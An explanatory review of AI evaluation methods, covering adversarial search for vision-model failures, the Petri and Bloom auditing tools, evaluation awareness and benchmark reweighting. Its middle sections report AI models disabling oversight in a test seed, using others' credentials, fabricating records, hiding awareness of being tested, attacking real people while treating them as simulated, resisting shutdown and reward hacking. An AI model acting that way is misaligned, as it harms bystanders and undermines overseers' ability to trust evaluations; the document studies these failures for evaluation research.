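Suppose a generator has d parameters, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A list of their values, u, produces a picture x_u and its correct answer y_u. The worst-case error of a model with learned weights θ is

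W(θ) = sup ℓ(θ, u) over all u in [0,1]^d, where ℓ(θ, u) = L(f_θ(x_u), y_u).

Here f_θ(x_u) is the model's output, and L measures how far it is from the correct answer. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no error exceeds, in practice the largest error. W does not depend on how often each situation occurs, so a scene that random sampling would almost never produce can determine its value.

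W is meaningful only if every item the generator can produce is solvable. If the generator sometimes hides all of a chair except its legs, the search will find those pictures, and W will measure how ambiguous they are. Even one unsolvable item in a million can set the maximum, though it hardly affects an average. Researchers who generate difficult game levels avoid this problem by searching for high regret, the gap between an agent's result and the best achievable one. An impossible level has zero regret because no agent can do better.

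### Four vision tasks

Nugent and Deng built four generators and tried to make every scene solvable, for example by placing objects only where other objects would not hide too much of them. They did not report how well people do on the worst scenes.

| Task | Parameters | What the model has to do | Error measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 25 | Estimate which way a wavy, chequered surface faces at each pixel | Average angle, in degrees |
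| Chair-Simple | 13 | Mark the pixels that belong to a chair in a simple room | Cross-entropy |
| Chair-Full | 69 | Do the same in a room with up to eight objects | Cross-entropy |
| Pose | 49 | Locate the joints of a human figure in a furnished room | Average distance, in millimetres |

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the pixels. It is 0 if that probability is 100% at every pixel, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 4.6 if it is 1%.

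For each task, the researchers trained small neural networks on 5.12 million generated scenes. They then searched for each network's worst scene with two million queries, split equally between two methods. DIRECT-L divides the parameter space into boxes, tests a point in each, and subdivides the most promising boxes. CMA-ES works in rounds:

1. It draws 512 settings from a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters.
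2. It generates the scenes and measures the network's error on each.
3. It moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the largest errors, then draws again.

Neither method needs access to the network's internals, but CMA-ES needs the error to change fairly smoothly with the parameters. If dimming the light a little raises the error a little, the search can follow that trend.

The researchers compared five training methods, using five networks for each, so the searches for one task used 50 million queries across 25 networks. They also tested each network on the worst scenes found for the other 24 and reported the largest error from any of these scenes. Even 50 million queries cannot cover the space systematically, because dividing each of Chair-Full's 69 parameters into only two ranges gives 2⁶⁹, or about 590 quintillion, combinations.

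### What the search found

The table compares ordinary training, which uses random scenes, with the researchers' adversarial training. Each figure is an average over five networks. "Random" means the largest error among 65,536 random scenes, and "search" means the largest error from the pooled searches.

| Task | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, search | Adversarial, random | Adversarial, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
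| Normals | 5.5° | 43.4° | 3.5° | 16.0° |
| Chair-Simple | 0.004 | 4.77 | 0.030 | 0.72 |
| Chair-Full | 0.016 | 2.50 | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| Pose | 114 mm | 569 mm | 97 mm | 320 mm |

On the normals task, search found an error about eight times the largest in the random test. The two results are compatible because large errors can be rare among random scenes. If 65,536 random scenes produce no error above 5.5 degrees, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about one random scene in 22,000 would exceed that level. But "random" here means that every setting of the generator is equally likely, which may not be true where the model is used. For example, a robot working in a room where the lighting causes large errors could encounter them every day.

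On Chair-Simple, the random test made the less safe networks look safer. The ordinary networks had a much smaller maximum error on random scenes than the adversarially trained ones, but their worst error under search was more than six times that of the adversarially trained networks.

The adversarial training method, Simple-PAT, uses the same kind of search. Each training step uses 32 random scenes and 224 scenes from 16 small CMA-ES searches, which keep moving towards scenes the network currently gets wrong. Every 40 steps, the program restarts the four least useful searches, meaning those that find only small errors or have drifted close to another search. In one run on the normals task, the most heavily sampled 1% of the parameter space received 40 times as many scenes as it would under random sampling.

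Simple-PAT reduced worst-case error by a factor of 3.15 compared with ordinary training (geometric mean over the four tasks). It also beat the best alternative on each task by an average factor of 2.63. One alternative drew random scenes and trained only on the worst 5% of each batch. That method can learn only from the hard scenes it happens to draw, which probably explains much of its disadvantage.

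Simple-PAT raised the median error from 0.9 to 1.7 degrees on normals and from 16 to 27 millimetres on pose. Nugent and Deng consider this a minor drawback compared with the reduction in worst-case error. However, they trained and tested the networks on scenes from the same generators, so the results do not show that the networks would be more reliable on real photographs.

### Released models

The researchers also searched for failures in three released models that had not trained on their scenes. MoGe-2 estimates surface shape, SAM 3 marks objects in pictures, and SAM 3D Body estimates human poses. Each search used one million queries, except the pose search, which used 100,000 because that model takes a lot of compute to run.

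| Model and task | Median error | Largest in 65,536 random scenes | Largest found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGe-2, normals | 18.9° | 52.0° | 69.8° |
| SAM 3, Chair-Simple | 0.0017 | 3.29 | 2.98 |
| SAM 3, Chair-Full | 0.0029 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| SAM 3D Body, pose | 68 mm | 841 mm | 1,020 mm |

On both chair tasks, the worst error was more than 270 times the median, partly because the median is close to zero. A cross-entropy of 0.79 is still a serious failure, equivalent to giving the correct answer a 45% chance at every pixel. The pose model's worst error, an average of more than a metre per joint, is easier to interpret. Some of these failures may reflect the unfamiliar look of computer-generated scenes. MoGe-2's median error was already large, and it increased when the pictures were smaller than the model normally receives.

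### Why search gives only a lower bound

A search finds only the largest error among the items it tried, so the true worst case is at least that large and could be much larger. For example, 65,536 random Chair-Simple scenes included a larger error by SAM 3 than a search with a million queries found.

Pooling the searches exposed the same problem on Chair-Full. The worst-case error of the adversarially trained networks rose by a factor of 2.65 when the researchers tested them on scenes found by searching other networks, compared with at most 1.58 for the other training methods. Adversarial training had seemed to reduce worst-case error almost fivefold compared with the best alternative, but after pooling the reduction was 2.74-fold. The weaker search had understated the error most for the adversarially trained networks because their failures were harder to find.

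This complicates comparisons between models. Searching each model separately is fairer than using a fixed test set built from one model's mistakes, but the searches may not be equally thorough even if every model gets the same number of queries.

The generator's design also affects how much a search can find. In an early version of the chair tasks, a small change in an object's position or size changed its colour completely, so the error varied unpredictably and the search had no trend to follow. On Chair-Simple, searching each adversarially trained network separately found an average worst case of 0.17, while the pooled searches found 1.66. After the researchers gave colour its own parameters and made other changes, the figures were 0.64 and 0.72. An evaluator who had run only the separate searches on the early version would have thought these networks had almost no serious failures.

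On the normals task, pooling raised the worst case by no more than 5% for any training method. This agreement between the searches is some evidence that they missed little, although similar searches could all miss the same failure.

### Petri and Bloom

Tools for finding harmful behaviour in a language model use a second language model to invent situations and respond to what the model being tested does, because a conversation has no short list of numbers for a search to adjust.

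Petri (Anthropic, 2025) starts from a seed instruction that a researcher writes in ordinary language. One seed has a second model, called the auditor, pose as a hospital administrator who wants an AI system to review a patient's case. The patient's files include a memo revealing that the hospital will shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. The AI system has access to a settings file that can turn off the hospital's monitoring for this behaviour. The auditor writes the administrator's messages, the files and the tool responses, and watches whether the system disables its oversight before recommending a costly treatment.

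If an approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 qualities, such as whether the model deceived the user. In the first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. There was slight evidence that some judges scored models from their own family more favourably.

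Petri's coverage depends mainly on the seeds. Anthropic found that models were not especially good at inventing scenarios from scratch, though they could turn one seed into many variations. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and covered situations such as several AI agents colluding. The judge also has a general category for misaligned behaviour, so it can flag behaviour that the seed's author did not expect. But the auditor is unlikely to reach a kind of situation that no seed suggests.

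The average score also depends on the choice of seeds. If only ten of the 181 seeds give a model a reason to deceive anyone, even a very deceptive model will have a low average deception score. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare models because the number of seeds that could elicit each behaviour is largely arbitrary.

Bloom, described by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, measures how often a model shows one named behaviour. It works in four stages:

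1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, and any examples, and works out what to test.
2. It writes scenarios that might elicit the behaviour.
3. It acts out each scenario with the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. For each model and behaviour, they ran three sets of 100 conversations.

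Bloom's users can set how varied the scenarios should be. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations has ten distinct scenarios, each in five versions. A model that was not shown the setting rated sets with higher settings as more diverse, which suggests that the setting works as intended. Diversity is a weaker property than coverage, because Bloom has no list of features that could be used to check for gaps.

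The scenarios also depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues generated questions to test for political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model they tried, while GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones. An evaluator who changed the writing model would sample a different part of the problem space.

To validate Bloom, the researchers instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, such as becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. They compared these models with ordinary versions, without telling Bloom's judge about the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, although the researchers had refined the judging instructions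 partly by studying that model's mistakes.

These are good results for habits that appear often, but they are less informative about rare behaviour, which a set of 50 conversations will probably miss.

A low elicitation rate can also mean the search was weak, as with the vision models. When GPT-5 played the user, the model with the enthusiasm habit scored only about one point higher than the ordinary version, compared with about six points higher when other models played the user.

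Gupta and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. Bloom is less suitable for tasks with objectively correct answers, such as checking whether code works, because the judge may be unable to verify the answer. It cannot guarantee that two tests differ by exactly one word, as a contrast set might require. It also simulates tools and people, so it cannot test behaviour that depends on real consequences.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar use of auditor agents, which change a task after seeing how the model responded. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's existing tests, researchers confirm the finding and build a fixed test to check later models for the same fault.

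### Models that notice the test

An invented situation can differ from a real one in ways a model detects. A user might behave implausibly, or a file might contain exactly the evidence needed to prompt misconduct. If the model acts differently because the situation looks like a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models with Bloom, and four repeatedly voiced this suspicion without being asked: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.

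A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure, from Anthropic's own audits, of how this awareness affects behavior. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and a judge scored how strongly that activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The score was high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

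OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate estimates of the level of misbehaviour.

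Counting how often a model says it is being tested can greatly understate how often it recognises a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

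To make scenarios more realistic in Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seeds to include more ordinary detail and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expects that unvoiced awareness also fell but has no firm evidence of how much.

Greater realism also made the opportunity for misconduct easier to miss. The rewritten scenarios often placed it later in the conversation, among routine material, and some models did not notice it. This is probably one reason several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could mistake the decrease for better behaviour.

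Another approach is to base more of the test on real use. Anthropic has since handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that can run tests with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI replays real conversations, with personal details removed, and has different models continue them. For tasks that involve tools, a language model still has to simulate the tools' responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that they are simulated.

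A model sometimes believes a real situation is simulated. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on, against real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

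## What scores on these benchmarks allow one to conclude

The builder of a covering or adversarial test chooses how often each situation appears. A covering test might give every cell the same number of items, while an adversarial test might contain only items that some model got wrong. A score of 70% on either test therefore does not mean the system will fail 30% of the time in use.

### Weighting by frequency in use

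An evaluator can estimate performance in use with the same weighted sum that describes a random test, taking the weights from real use instead of the collected data. If w_c is cell c's share of real use, and a_c is the system's accuracy there, then

expected accuracy = Σ w_c a_c.

The table compares two imaginary systems under two sets of weights.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | Average if 1% of cases are rare | Average with equal weights |
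|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 40% | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| System B | 95% | 90% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

The first average suits a buyer who needs one system for everything, knows that rare cases make up 1% of use and considers all errors equally serious. This buyer should choose A, which makes about 26 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with about 50 for B. B becomes the better choice if rare cases make up more than 5.7% of use, or if an error in a rare case is more than about six times as serious as an error in a common one.

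The equal-weights average is useful when nobody knows the mix of cases or when the mix is likely to change. It also shows a developer how much of the problem space a system can handle, but it is not the error rate users will experience. Someone deciding whether a system should handle rare cases needs only the rare-case figures, 40% and 90%. If a program can recognise rare cases in advance, the best choice is to send them to B and everything else to A, for an average of 97.9%. The worst-case error found by an automated search does not belong in any of these averages, because it does not reflect how often such cases occur.

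Changing the weights gives the right answer only if accuracy within each cell is the same in the test as in use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states this assumption in its method for estimating deployment scores. The test must also include every kind of case that occurs in use, because changing the weights can't replace missing results. Adversarial items usually violate the first condition. If the builder had picked the rare cases because A failed them, A's true accuracy on rare cases would be higher than 40%.

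Simple averages can also mislead when use is spread evenly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with riskier answers in the longer gaps between them. If spans of two and eight metres alternate, the average span is five metres. But 80% of the bridge's length is made up of long spans, so the average span length at a randomly chosen point is 6.8 metres. If the pylons are placed at random, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap. Adding more pylons shortens the gaps but doesn't change this ratio. This is a theoretical model, and people who mostly ask about subjects a system knows well would tend to encounter shorter gaps than average.

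### Reporting results by situation

A reader can apply different weights only if the evaluator publishes more than an average. Burnell and colleagues propose four guidelines:

1. Break down performance by features that are known or expected to affect it, and explain how any overall score combines the results.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label every item with its features.
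3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each item, with separate results for repeated runs.
4. Publish information about each item, including its correct answer and feature labels.

The main example is a face classifier with 90% overall accuracy but a 34.5% error rate for darker-skinned women. An organisation serving mostly darker-skinned women would have to expect accuracy closer to 65.5% than to 90%, but could not know this from the overall score.

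A breakdown can also show that two systems have different strengths. Burnell and colleagues describe an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital that looked only at the averages might replace its radiologists, when combining their readings with the system's would work better.

A 2018 analysis found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. Researchers have few incentives to prepare item-by-item results for release, and some fear that others will find flaws in their work or publish follow-up analyses first. Item-by-item results are useful even without feature labels, because other researchers can add the labels later. More of this data is now available. For example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) comes with the outputs and scores of 53 models on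 56 benchmarks.

The fourth guideline can conflict with protecting a test from contamination. A builder who keeps the items secret can still publish each item's feature labels and results. Outsiders could then reweight the scores, but they could not check the labels or look for new features.

### Small cells

Breaking a score down into subscores leaves fewer items for each one. At 80% accuracy on 30 independent items, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 66% to 94%. Even 30 items per cell would require 30,720 items in a problem space with 1,024 cells.

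A cell with no observed failures may still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 5% when r is roughly 3/n. An evaluator who sees no failures in 30 trials can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 10%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be a random sample of the situation in question, so 30,000 versions of one template would not be enough.

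An evaluator who looks at many cells will also find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 cells, with 30 items per cell. The lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will be about 66% on average, and an evaluator who reported only that cell would describe a weakness that doesn't exist. If the evaluator tests each cell for a difference at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

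The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each p-value must be at most 0.25%. The Holm–Bonferroni method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. With p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040, only the first result is significant under Bonferroni, while the first two are significant under Holm–Bonferroni.

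Burnell and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple comparisons, using a large and varied set of items, and choosing the important features in advance where possible. One of their own examples falls short of this advice. They cite Odouard and Mitchell's small test on ARC-style puzzles as a sign that "boundary" is a harder concept for AI systems than "top" or "bottom". If the program tested were equally good at both kinds of puzzle, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in three.

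### Predicting success from an item's demands

An evaluator can use all the items together to learn how their features affect success, instead of measuring each cell separately. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. It describes each item by 18 demands, most rated from 0 (not needed) to 5 or more. Eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

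GPT-4o rated the items using a written guide with three examples for each level. For instance, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The ratings agreed well with those of five people who had discussed a sample of items and reached a consensus, averaging 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

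The researchers define a model's ability on a demand as the level at which it succeeds on half the items, counting only items where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It answered 62% of the items behind this estimate correctly, but repeating the hardest of them 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%. The ability estimate would stay at 4.3 because it depends on the success rate at each level, not the number of items.

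To predict success on individual items, they trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using only the 19 numbers. They compared these predictors with a language model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a predictor ranks successes above failures, with guessing scoring 0.5. The figures are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

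| Items to predict | Predictor using demands | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Items from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Items from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where their predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. But predictions became less reliable for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to the poor coverage of their 20 benchmarks, which leave out many combinations of demands and contain few extremely hard items.

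Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes this research (since published in *Nature*), reports an accuracy of about 88% in predicting whether GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B succeed. GPT-4o got 71% of the items right in the 2025 version of the study, so a baseline that always predicted success would have been 71% accurate for that model.

### Later tests of such predictions

In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to coding agents, which are language models with tools for working on software. They predicted each task's difficulty from its description, code and tests, among other things. On new tasks from four benchmarks included in training, the AUC was 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. On two benchmarks left out of training, their best method scored 0.70 and 0.74, compared with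 baselines of 0.57 and 0.64.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) argues that AUC can make poor predictions of task difficulty look good. In the paper's data, a baseline that assumed every task was equally hard had an AUC of 0.72. A second baseline, which gave each task its benchmark's average difficulty, reached 0.81, even though it cannot distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Both baselines score above 0.5 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, whatever the task.

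Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so the first problem does not affect their results. The second problem might affect them, because a predictor can perform better by using differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

Krsteski and Meyer instead checked how well predictions ranked tasks by difficulty within a benchmark, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation with actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks and 0.23 when it did not. These predictions could help a builder choose new items for an existing benchmark, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing on a new one.

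Success can also depend on a model's tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500. More ability usually helps, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. They therefore model the probability of success as

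P = K σ(a(θ − b₁)) σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the limits of the range that suits the item, a sets how sharply success falls outside that range, K scales the peak to 1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with ability estimates worked better than using either alone. The researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards each tendency, so it is less clear how well the method predicts milder, natural differences.

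Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, estimated the abilities of six AI systems and asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was for their work. Each system's score is an average of its abilities weighted by importance, so a system can score well despite lacking an ability that the job requires. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which systems to try out, but say that the scores do not replace a trial.

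### Constructed tests and behaviour in use

All these predictions are about other benchmark items or ratings of work, not results in use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the real outcomes they are meant to represent. Benchmarks on the same topic can also rank models very differently. Diddee and colleagues found that models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could come almost last at completing passages on the subject. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) shows that models with higher scores on ARC's abstract puzzles do not necessarily do better on LMArena, which ranks models by people's preferences. This is only weak evidence about use, since the answer people prefer may not be the most useful one.

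*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), provides more direct evidence. It compared two ways to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave. The other replayed a random sample of recent conversations, with the new model writing the next reply. After each release, the researchers measured how often the model actually misbehaved. The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about the use of tools.

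When the actual rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Replayed conversations were right 92% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour, and 84% of the time across all 20 kinds. The 54% and 92% figures come from a few dozen comparisons at most, but the gap between them is large.

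Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, replayed conversations gave better estimates than challenging prompts for six of the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered. Overall, they did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which was hard to beat because many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than this assumption for eight.

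The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers also replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product, such as imperfectly simulated tools. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the mix of requests changes slowly enough for past use to provide reasonable weights for the next model.

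Williams and colleagues continue to recommend deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe failures, which a random sample of conversations could easily miss.

Most outside evaluators have no access to a company's conversations, but replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, also gave useful, though weaker, predictions.
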